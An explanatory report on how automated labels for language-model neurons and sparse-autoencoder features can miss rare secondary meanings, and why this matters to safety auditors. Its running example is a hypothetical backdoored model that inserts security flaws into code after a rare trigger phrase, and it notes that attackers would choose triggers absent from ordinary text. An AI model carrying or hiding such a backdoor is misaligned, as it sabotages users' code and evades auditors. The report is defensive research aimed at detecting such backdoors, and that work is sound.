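# How one-line feature descriptions can miss rare meanings that matter for safety

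## Features, their labels and the ways a meaning can go missing

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, and whatever the model has learned about grammar, facts or its instructions has to pass through these lists. Interpretability researchers try to break the lists into units that they can study one at a time. They find out which texts each unit responds to and give it a short description, such as "legal terms and court case references". A model can have millions of units, so other language models now write most of the descriptions.

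A one-line description of a feature can be true but incomplete. A feature described as responding to court cases may also respond to a phrase that appears once in a million passages, and nobody reading the description would know. This hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters a lot to someone checking a model for hidden or dangerous behaviour, because such behaviour is often designed to be rare.

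The simplest unit is a neuron, a single number in one of the network's middle layers that the model computes for each token. That number is the neuron's activation on the token. Researchers can also build a unit from a weighted combination of many neurons and read its activation in the same way. This report calls both kinds of unit features. A feature fires on a token when its activation is above zero, or above a small threshold the researcher chooses, and its label is the short description that goes with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), reserves the word "feature" for structures tied to a concept that people can recognise. The looser sense is more useful here because the difficulty is that nobody knows everything a unit responds to.

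### Why one neuron may serve several patterns

Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to two or more unrelated patterns. A neuron that responds to only one is called monosemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

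The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more patterns than it has neurons, so the hypothesis is that it gives each pattern its own combination of neurons and lets the combinations overlap. Overlap does little harm as long as the patterns seldom occur together, because the whole combination then identifies which pattern is present. If that is right, a rare pattern can share neurons with little harm, and it would be no surprise to find one in neurons that a common pattern already uses.

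Neurons may take on more than one meaning even without the crowding. Bricken and colleagues give a toy calculation with one neuron, either on or off, and four equally likely patterns, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, which gives an average loss (the penalty that training drives down) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training would favour the neuron that fires on both.

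Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large models as a hypothesis, and it was directly challenged in the autumn of 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the classic examples, and estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in one open model have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

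Neither result rules out a rare second meaning. A neuron with one main function can also have minor ones, and a neuron that never does two things at once can still do different things in different texts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which supports Cammarata's side of the argument, finds that most neurons have either one mode or one that far outweighs the rest. But it also documents a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode.

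### What a sparse autoencoder does

If models do store patterns as combinations of neurons, one remedy is to look for the combinations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train for this purpose on the first one's activations. It takes the vector *x* of activations at one place in the model, for one token, and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, an encoder computes how strongly each entry is present, and a decoder adds the entries up again:

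$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature *i*, and $d_i$ is that feature's direction, the vector it contributes to the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$. Training sets the weights $W_e$, the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$, and the directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that most features are silent on most tokens. The training loss, in the form that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) give in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, is

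$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i(x).$$

Its first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and its second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, with α setting the balance. Dictionaries can be much larger than the layer they describe. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

The resulting features are often specific. One that Cunningham and colleagues examined fires mostly on apostrophes and weakly on other punctuation, and removing it makes the model less likely to write the "s" that follows. But the loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and has no term for meaning. Researchers hope for clean meanings as a by-product and frequently get them, though some SAE features still mix senses, such as the one in *MetaSAEs* (2026) that fires on both baked cookies and browser cookies.

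### From texts to a label

Neurons and SAE features don't come with names. *SAGE* (2025) formally defines labelling a feature as finding a natural-language explanation that accurately describes the set of input patterns that activate it. By that definition, a label that covers nearly all of the set is still incomplete.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated labelling at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and most later pipelines adapt their procedure. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model and keep passages on which the feature fires, usually those where it fires most strongly. They show a handful of these, with the activations marked, to a language model called the label writer, which writes a short description. A language model acting as the scorer then gets the description and some other passages, without the activations,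 and predicts where the feature fires. The label scores higher when these predictions match the real activations more closely.

The open-source research group EleutherAI, which adapted the procedure to SAE features, puts brackets around the words that make a feature fire instead of listing numbers. A label writer might be given separate sentences with "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" in brackets, and should produce a label like "idioms". At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features this way would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on the model used, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

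The first results were modest. OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and just over 1,000 of the labels, about a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or better, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI suggested that one reason was that a short description may not fit a neuron with many distinct meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that later methods have the same problem because they allow only one description per neuron, which produces vague generalisations that miss specific patterns.

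A label can mention more than one thing. Cunningham and colleagues print a label that lists the number "5", along with moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a feature with five unrelated meanings can score as well as a feature with one, if its label lists all five.

### Why auditors depend on labels

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, puts the number of SAE features at 100,000 to 10 million per model, far too many to inspect by hand. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the field already has millions of features but too few good labels for them. There is also more to interpret in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its predictions to stay nearly unchanged, and found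 that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

To find out whether a model has features for deception, for example, an auditor searches the labels for that word, or has a language model search them, and inspects the matching features. Public catalogues such as Neuronpedia exist partly to support such searches. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using the neurons' automated descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly, and a readout of what each adds to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Because the descriptions were used alongside other evidence, these results do not show that searching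 labels alone would have worked.

Auditors can sometimes find relevant features without relying on labels. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of models with planted objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert, Lunaria Mousse. The auditors ranked features by how much more they fired in texts that showed the objective than in control texts, and found features whose strongest passages named the mousse. However, the comparison needs transcripts in which the model already misbehaves. Auditors who do not know what triggers the behaviour have no such transcripts and must still read labels. Not every laboratory still aims for a full inventory of parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted towards safety work likely to have an effect within 18 months.

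A search of feature labels covers very little text. McCann reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled and found that the labels averaged 2.98 words. The experts gave 101 of the features the same label, "plural nouns". They added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes contained a hedge such as "mostly", "mainly" or "except". The experts evidently knew that their labels did not cover everything, but a pipeline that stores only the labels loses these hedges.

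### Incomplete labels and wrong ones

Someone with access to a model's training can plant a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, called a backdoor trigger, appears. The trigger is usually rare. Suppose it is the phrase "copper lantern", and the tampered model inserts security flaws into any code it writes after the phrase appears in its input.

Suppose also that one feature of this model is labelled "dates in contracts". In a collection of a million passages, it fires on such dates ("This Agreement is made as of 4 March 2019") in 2,000 passages, with activations between 4 and 10. It also fires at about 9 on "copper lantern", which occurs in two passages of the collection, both antique listings.

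The label "dates in contracts" is incomplete rather than wrong. It accounts for 2,000 of the 2,002 passages on which the feature fires, or 99.9%. A wrong label, such as "names of shipping companies", would lead a scorer to mispredict nearly everywhere. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) offers a test that helps to separate the two faults. It treats a label as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to some concept. "Dates in contracts" fails on "only", because the feature also fires on antique listings. Plain "dates" would fail on "all" as well, because the feature does not fire on birthdays or train timetables.

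Labels often have small omissions. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but whose label might mention only "don't". Shone and Dunlap show a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the model's output both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description does not mention John. The omission is perhaps excusable, because the description was meant to cover what makes the neuron fire, not what it adds to the output, but an auditor searching for "John" would still miss the neuron.

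People can usually spot a wrong label from its low score or as soon as they open the examples, but an incomplete label can still score well. An auditor looking for "sabotage" or "insecure code" also has no reason to open a feature labeled as being about dates in contracts.

### Four cases

A feature's main meaning is the pattern shared by most of the examples shown to the label writer. Any other distinct pattern that makes the feature fire is a secondary meaning. How a label comes to omit a secondary meaning depends on how often that pattern occurs in text and how strongly the feature responds to it. The contract-date feature, with different numbers, can illustrate each case.

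| Case | Secondary meaning | Passages in a million | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but strong | "copper lantern" | 2 | about 9 |
| Common but weak | evasive answers in interviews | 20,000 | about 1 |
| Rare and weak | "copper lantern" | 2 | about 1 |
| Absent from the collection | "copper lantern" | 0 | unknown, perhaps 9 |

Passages with a rare meaning that activates the feature strongly appear near the top of any list ranked by activation. Whether the label writer sees them depends on how many passages it gets and how the researchers picked them. Even if it does see one, a single antique listing among nineteen contracts looks a lot like noise.

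Which meaning counts as a feature's main one depends partly on how passages are sampled. Evasive answers activate this feature only weakly, but they outnumber contract dates ten to one. Evasion would be the main meaning in a sample drawn evenly from all the passages that activate the feature, but a sample of the strongest passages would contain no evasive answers.

When a meaning is both rare and weak, finding a passage that shows it takes luck, and a faint activation on a phrase about lamps gives nobody a reason to investigate. This is also the case where it is least clear that leaving the meaning out of the label does any harm.

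A phrase that is missing from the collection is a worse problem than a rare one, because drawing more examples does not help. The label writer cannot see the phrase, and the scorer's test passages normally come from the same collection, so the label "dates in contracts" could earn a perfect score despite omitting it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they only describe a correlation. An attacker choosing a trigger has a strong reason to pick a phrase that ordinary text does not contain.

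Only some of these cases make a feature polysemantic as Barez and colleagues define the term. They call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and if interventions on those activations (turning the neuron up or down by hand) influence the model's behaviour for both concepts. The definition doesn't depend on frequency, so the feature with the rare but strong trigger qualifies if it helps to cause the sabotage. A feature with a strong trigger that no collection contains would also qualify, although nobody could demonstrate this from the collection.

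A rule that ignores weak activations also misses weak meanings. Under it, a feature for contract dates that also fires weakly on 20,000 evasive answers would count only as a feature for contract dates. The rule is reasonable if weak activations do nothing, and it keeps researchers from calling every noisy neuron polysemantic, but a low count of polysemantic neurons under this rule is no evidence that weak secondary meanings are rare. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate also depends on how weak an activation one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines.

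## Which texts the label writer sees

A label writer usually works from a few dozen passages at most. The selection depends on the collection of text and the rule for picking examples from it, and either can exclude all examples of a secondary meaning.

### Rules for picking examples

The oldest way to choose texts for the label writer is to take the passages where the feature fires most strongly. OpenAI used the top five for each neuron in 2023, according to *FADE* (2025), a study of why good features get bad descriptions. The method is still used in *ScopeSAE* (2026), which sends GPT-4o only a feature's strongest passages and asks for its "dominant trigger type" ("trigger" here means whatever makes the feature fire, not a backdoor).

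Researchers can instead draw at random from all the passages that activate the feature, or sort those passages into bands by activation strength and take a fixed number from each band. Some researchers combine selection methods. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, and asks for a one-sentence label.

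### The arithmetic of a random sample

Random picking is the easiest rule to analyse. If a secondary meaning makes up a share *p* of the passages that activate a feature, one random passage misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* passages all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the label writer gets at least one example of it is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of activating passages with the secondary meaning | 10 examples | 40 examples | 1,000 examples |
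|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 10% |

The contract-date feature fires on 2,000 contract passages and two antique listings with the phrase "copper lantern", so it belongs in the 0.1% row. Forty random examples would include at least one of the listings about 4% of the time. The label writer would have to read about 1,550 of the 2,002 passages to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

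A rare trigger is harder to find in a feature that fires often, because the chance of seeing it depends on its share of the feature's activations, not on how rare the phrase is in text generally. If this feature also fired on 20,000 evasive interview answers, the two listings would fall to about 0.01% of its activating passages, and the chance of seeing one would fall to about 0.4%.

A label writer can also easily dismiss a single example as noise. If 1% of examples have the secondary meaning, the chance that a sample of forty includes at least two of them is only 6%.

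If all *n* random examples fit the label, a researcher can also estimate how common exceptions could still be. The upper limit, with 95% confidence, is the share *p* at which a sample of *n* would contain no exceptions 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With 40 examples, the limit is about 7% of the activating passages, or about 140 passages for the contract-date feature. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples that all fit the label, and the limit applies only to the collection that the examples came from.

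Sorting passages by activation strength does not necessarily improve these odds. Suppose researchers divide the 2,002 passages into ten bands of about 200 and draw four from each, and both listings fall in the top band. The listings make up 1% of that band, compared with 0.1% of all the passages, but only four of the forty examples come from it, so the chance of including a listing is still about 4%. The chance could be higher if the bands covered equal ranges of activation instead of equal numbers of passages. If only 20 passages, including both listings, fell in the top range, four draws from it would include at least one listing 37% of the time.

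### When the strongest examples take over

If the label writer sees only the strongest examples, the label can miss the common meaning instead of the rare one. Suppose "copper lantern" instead occurred in 40 passages and activated the feature at 12, above any contract date. The top twenty examples would then all be antique listings, and the label might be "antique lanterns". That label would cover 40 of the 2,040 passages on which the feature fires, or 2%, and would leave out the contracts.

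Someone looking for a backdoor might welcome this result, because such an odd label is a reason to look more closely at the feature. But the rule favours whatever makes the feature fire most strongly, dangerous or not, so it would hide a worrying pattern that was common but weak, like the evasive answers.

Some pipelines deliberately avoid selecting only the strongest passages. *FADE* collects the 1,000 strongest sentences for each feature, about 0.001% of its text, and draws examples from them at random "to avoid outliers in terms of activation". This is sensible if the outliers are noise. But if two listings were the strongest passages, taking the top 15 would include both, whereas 15 random draws from the top 1,000 would include at least one only about 3% of the time.

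Even when the label writer sees an example of a secondary meaning, the label may not mention it, because the instructions usually ask for what the examples have in common. Under the prompt used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), label writers need not mention uninformative examples and must not list possible explanations. Label writers sometimes miss even the common pattern. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tool for diagnosing bad labels, has a category called "Missed Context" for labels that omit a topic, domain or tone shared by the examples. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as upper limits on how often a secondary meaning reaches the label.

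### What the 2024 comparison found

EleutherAI compared several rules for picking example texts in July 2024 and found that labels written from the strongest examples were narrow and failed to describe weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, followed with a larger test on more than 500 features of an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them. For each feature, it had to distinguish 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, from 100 that did not. The detection score is the share of passages it sorted correctly, and guessing gives about 0.5.

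The median score was 0.74 for labels written from random examples, 0.74 for labels from banded examples and 0.72 for labels from the strongest examples. This gap is small compared with the spread within each group, where the middle half of the features scored from roughly 0.62 to 0.85. The strongest examples did slightly better on a measure that takes less compute, which compares numerical summaries of the label and the passage (0.70, against 0.66 for random and 0.68 for banded). The close match between random and banded picking is what one would expect from bands of equal size.

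Individual features differed much more. The label for one feature clearly lost secondary meanings because of how the examples were picked. The feature fires on "buffer", on "buff" and "buffs" in the sense of enthusiasts, and on the television character Buffy. When the label writer saw the strongest examples, it described only the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, and the label had a detection score of 0.74. When it saw random examples, it also mentioned enthusiasts and Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93.

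Another feature shows the opposite failure, where a wider sample made the main meaning harder to see without adding a usable second one. Given the feature's strongest examples, the label writer described food and events involving food, often with leftovers, and the label scored 0.89. Given random examples, it wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

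The experiment provides little evidence about rare meanings, however. A meaning found in 0.1% of a feature's activating passages would be missing from about nine in ten random sets of 100, so a label that left it out would usually do no worse on the test. The Buffy examples affected the result because they were common enough to appear in the test.

The same goes for tests of how many examples to show. Paulo and colleagues found that the median detection score rose from 0.71 with ten examples to 0.74 with forty, then fell to 0.73 with sixty. *FADE* also found modest gains from increasing the number of examples, in its case from five to fifty. Its "clarity" measure, which checks whether new texts written to fit the label activate the feature, rose from 0.63 to 0.69 for neurons and from 0.56 to 0.60 for SAE features. A team that tuned its pipeline by these scores would have little reason to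 go beyond about forty examples, although at that number a meaning with a 0.1% share is absent 96% of the time. Today's label writers are far more capable than Llama 3.1 and may be better at picking up on a single odd example, but the sample still has to include it.

### One neuron, several meanings

So far *p* has been a share of the activating passages in one collection. It can be completely different in another collection. The best-known demonstration of this predates automated labelling. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the sentences that gave it the highest values.

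The top sentences for neuron 221 in a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as talks about a new football stadium. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each collection showed a clear pattern, so someone who had looked at only one would probably have stopped looking.

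To test whether this was a coincidence, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a separate random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. They chose 25 neurons at random and 33 random directions (arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons), and took the top ten sentences for each. They also picked 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators checked each set for a shared property, such as a topic, phrase or length. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random.

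Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. When there was a pattern, it covered an average of about seven of the ten top sentences, compared with five of ten in the sets of random sentences. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. The samples were small, with only five to eight neuron sets from each collection, but the difference from random sentences is too large to be due to chance.

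Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes:

- **The collections are unlike one another.** Each occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, to the point that a simple linear classifier can usually tell from a sentence's numbers which collection it came from. The top sentences in one collection therefore come from a different region than the top sentences in another.
- **Similar sentences lie close together.** The sentences at the far edge of a region in any direction are often neighbours, and so tend to share a topic whether or not the neuron encodes it. This would explain why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.
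- **People find patterns too easily.** One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25.

They also tested whether a few strange sentences caused the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when they removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

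Some directions in BERT do keep a meaning in all four collections, but most of the regularities found in one collection did not carry over to all the others. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. This held for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four at once.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that the problem arose partly because the researchers looked only at highly activating inputs. This is a fair objection, and a wider sample from each collection might well have made the neat explanations less convincing. But a wider sample would still not have included song titles if the collection had none. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, concludes that an interpretation should also predict behaviour on texts unlike those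 it was based on.

### Does the same happen with SAE features?

A BERT neuron takes some value on every sentence, so every collection has a top ten for that neuron, even if none of its sentences contains what the neuron responds to. An SAE feature, by contrast, may never fire in a given collection. It would then get no label, which is arguably better than a misleading one.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had the same SAE features labelled separately on 10,000 short passages from each of four collections: the Pile (a large mixture of text), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. Of 258 features in the small model Pythia-160M that fired at least once on the Pile, 215 fired on Wikipedia, 223 on the code and only 190 on all four collections.

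They also measured how similar a feature's labels were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity was 0.84 between labels from different collections and 0.89 between labels from different random draws of ten among the top 100 passages in one collection. Rewordings of a single label averaged 0.94. A second, larger model gave the same order. Changing the collection therefore altered the labels more than redrawing the examples did, though these averages cannot show whether a label changed its subject or only its emphasis. (Redrawing the examples did upset the scores, which is a separate problem.)

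Comparing average scores can miss how a label depends on the texts its writer saw. Paulo and colleagues got nearly the same median detection score on the Pile (0.76) as on RedPajama (0.74), another large text collection. Labels therefore fit about equally well within each collection, but this comparison doesn't test whether a label written from one would hold in the other.

### Triggers outside the collection

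If the collection does not contain a trigger, *p* is zero and the 3/*n* bound gives no protection against that trigger, no matter how many clean examples a researcher reads.

Cleaning the text can remove more rare examples before the label writer sees them. *FADE* removed the shortest and longest 5% of sentences, along with duplicates and sentences made up only of numbers or special characters. These ordinary steps improve the examples for most features, but an attacker who wanted an unusual trigger might choose the kind of string they remove.

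More text helps with triggers that are merely rare, at a steep price. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out, for image models, how far a concept's measured match to a neuron can stray from its true match. For one common measure, AUROC, which rates how well the neuron's activations separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it, the error for a single concept stays below

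$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,|D|}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ρ is the share of inputs that contain the concept and |*D*| is the number of inputs. By this formula, a concept found in 0.1% of inputs needs about 250 times as many inputs as one found in half of them for the same guarantee. The result also assumes that the inputs are a random sample of those the researcher cares about. A trigger that someone has chosen for its absence from ordinary text breaks that assumption.

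Choosing a better-matched collection of texts may help more than enlarging it. In a 10-million-token sample of RedPajama, cut into 256-token passages, Paulo and colleagues found that about 15% of the features in their large Gemma SAE never fired. With the Pile, which they considered closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never fired. An auditor who has a suspect model's finetuning data could likewise run that data through the model. If an attacker poisoned the data, the collection would include the trigger, although the trigger might still account for a very small share of a feature's activations.

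Researchers can also try to construct inputs that strongly activate a feature, rather than search a collection of texts for them. This method, called feature synthesis, could in principle produce a phrase that nobody has ever written. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that current methods struggle to find backdoors, also called trojans.

If a model's SAE has a feature that responds only to the trigger, that feature won't fire on ordinary text and will get no label. An auditor could list the features that don't fire and examine them by other means, but if they make up 15% of the 131,000 features in one layer, the list will have nearly 20,000 entries, and even at 1% it will have about 1,300. If the trigger instead activates a feature that also has an everyday use, that feature won't be on the list, because it fires on ordinary text and has an ordinary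 label.

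## What weak activations contain and whether they matter

A feature that fires on ordinary text usually does so at many strengths. Labels tend to describe the strong activations, and several groups of researchers have checked how well they fit the weaker ones. The researchers broadly agree that labels fit worse as activations weaken, but they disagree about how much this matters.

### Checking a label band by band

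Researchers can check a finished label with the same activation bands that some of them use to pick examples. A person, a language model or a simple program judges how many of the passages sampled from each band fit the label.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers draw the bands. Suppose that, in the version of the contract-date feature that also fires on 20,000 evasive interview answers, those answers activate it at between 0.5 and 1.5, and the 2,000 contract dates at between 4 and 10. If each band holds a tenth of the passages (a decile), all the contracts land in the top band, where "dates in contracts" fits 91% of passages. The label fits nothing in the other nine bands, so its average across bands is 9%. If each band instead covers an equal range of activation, such as 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, the evasive answers fill only the bottom two bands and the contracts fill the top six.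 The label fits almost perfectly in six of the eight occupied bands, so the average is about 75%.

A third option is to weight each passage by its activation. If the contract dates average 7 and the evasive answers average 1, the contract dates account for about 41% of the feature's total activation. Bricken and colleagues also plot activations this way, reasoning that stronger activations have larger effects on the model's predictions.

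### How quickly labels stop fitting

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) included an early check of this kind, on neurons it had labelled in two image classifiers. For the neurons with the clearest labels, it sampled random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% by activation. The labels tended to fit the top 0.1% well, but the wider samples contained quite different things that were only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours fit the wider samples better than labels for more complex concepts.

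They made this comparison by eye, and they acknowledge that the makeup of the image collection explains part of the result. The percentages are shares of all the images, and a collection may contain few images of any one thing. The ImageNet validation set, a standard source of test images, has 50,000 images but only 50 in each class, so even a perfect neuron for one class would have no matching images beyond the top 0.1%.

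Some patterns in text are so easy to recognise that a program can check whether a feature's activations fit its label. Bricken and colleagues did this for an SAE feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. The share was 98% among tokens with activations above 5 and 25% among tokens that barely activated the feature. So three in four of the weakest activations did not fit the label, yet Arabic was still about 190 times as common among them as in the text overall.

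Some apparent misfits are grading errors. The same researchers compared a feature for DNA sequences with a program that recognised only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The two disagreed on some of the random examples taken at several activation strengths, but in all but two of these cases the text was DNA that the program had missed, for instance because of a space.

Most features have no such program. For a broader sample, one of the researchers graded 412 activation bands from 162 SAE features and neurons, without knowing which bands came from features and which from neurons. The median score was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Stronger bands matched the proposed meaning better than weaker ones. But the bands covered equal ranges of activation, so weak activations got no extra weight, even though most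 activations are usually weak.

Researchers soon had language models do the grading. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied SAE features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and used a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well texts fitted a feature's label. A score of 0 meant the feature was irrelevant to the whole passage, and 3 meant it cleanly identified the text that activated it. Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, chosen because they were easy to interpret. Strong activations all fitted well, and the fit declined as activations weakened. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. One for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

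*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique published soon afterwards, points out that most activations are weak. It estimates from Anthropic's graph that "Golden Gate Bridge" describes only the feature's strongest activations well, and that these make up less than 10% of the total. Opus had rated the typical passage where the feature fires as irrelevant to the bridge. This is a rough reading of a graph for one feature, but the practical worry is sound. A monitor that stopped a model whenever its "code error" feature fired would raise many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

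### What the weak passages have in common

When a feature's label doesn't fit the passages that activate it weakly, those passages may share some other meaning or none at all. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this without labels. A judge sees five passages and has to pick out the one "intruder" that does not activate the feature, which random guessing would get right 20% of the time. The other four passages all come from the same decile of activation strength, so the judge can succeed on weak passages even if they are unrelated to the strong ones.

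The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest deciles. On weak passages their accuracy was lower but still well above chance, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable features. Weak activations therefore carry some information, at least in these SAEs.

In a second experiment, all five passages activated the feature, and the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, had to find the one from a different activation decile. If a feature had a single meaning that was simply present or absent, the judge would do no better than chance. It picked out a passage from the weakest decile among four from the strongest 51% of the time. It found a strong passage among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, worse than chance, perhaps because the strong passage looked like the clearest example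 of whatever the group had in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't both have one meaning and be simply on or off. However, the test cannot distinguish a different meaning from a fainter version of the same one, a difference that would matter a great deal to an auditor.

Some of the incoherence comes from the dictionary that supplies the features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a model component's output from that component's input instead of reconstructing a single internal state. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared about 500 features from each, using EleutherAI's labelling and scoring procedure with passages from every tenth of the activation range. In one comparison on the small model Pythia-160M, transcoder features had an overall detection score of 79%, against 70% for SAE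 features. Transcoder labels also lost accuracy more slowly as activations weakened, so training the dictionary differently can apparently help a feature keep one meaning over more of its range.

The problem also occurs in transcoders. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a transcoder feature that, in the top seven deciles of its range, seems to fire inside the explanatory comments of Python functions. In the lower deciles, it fires in many contexts unrelated to code. Its label covers symbols that mark comments, code blocks and mathematical operations, but not those other contexts. The transcoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations on each token, so activations that were weak for this feature were still stronger than those of nearly all other features on the same token.

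Recent studies often sample from the whole activation range but then average the results. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests labels on up to 50 activating passages spread over four bands and reports averages across features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a protein-structure prediction model, runs six intruder trials in every decile that has enough activations and counts a feature as interpretable if its average accuracy is at least 50%. The median feature had 42 trials, or seven deciles. Perfect accuracy in three deciles and guessing in the other four would average 54%, so a feature could pass even if most of its range were uninterpretable.

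### The argument that weak activations are mostly noise

Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little. They suggest several reasons why labels fit these activations poorly, some of them harmless. The strength of a feature might reflect the model's confidence that something is present, or how typical an example is. A weak activation would then be a less certain or less typical case of the main meaning, and the label would need no addition. The label might also be slightly off in a way that shows up only in weak activations, or the SAE might separate related patterns imperfectly.

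Weak activations are closest to pure noise when they come from interference. A feature's activation depends on how far the model's internal state points in that feature's direction, and the directions of different features overlap. Suppose two features' directions have a cosine of 0.1 (0 means no overlap, and 1 means identical). If the first feature's pattern is present at strength 10, the second feature gets a reading of 10 × 0.1 = 1, even though the text contains nothing that the second feature represents. The SAE's offsets can cancel some of these false readings, but several small overlaps on the same token can still add up and push a feature above zero.

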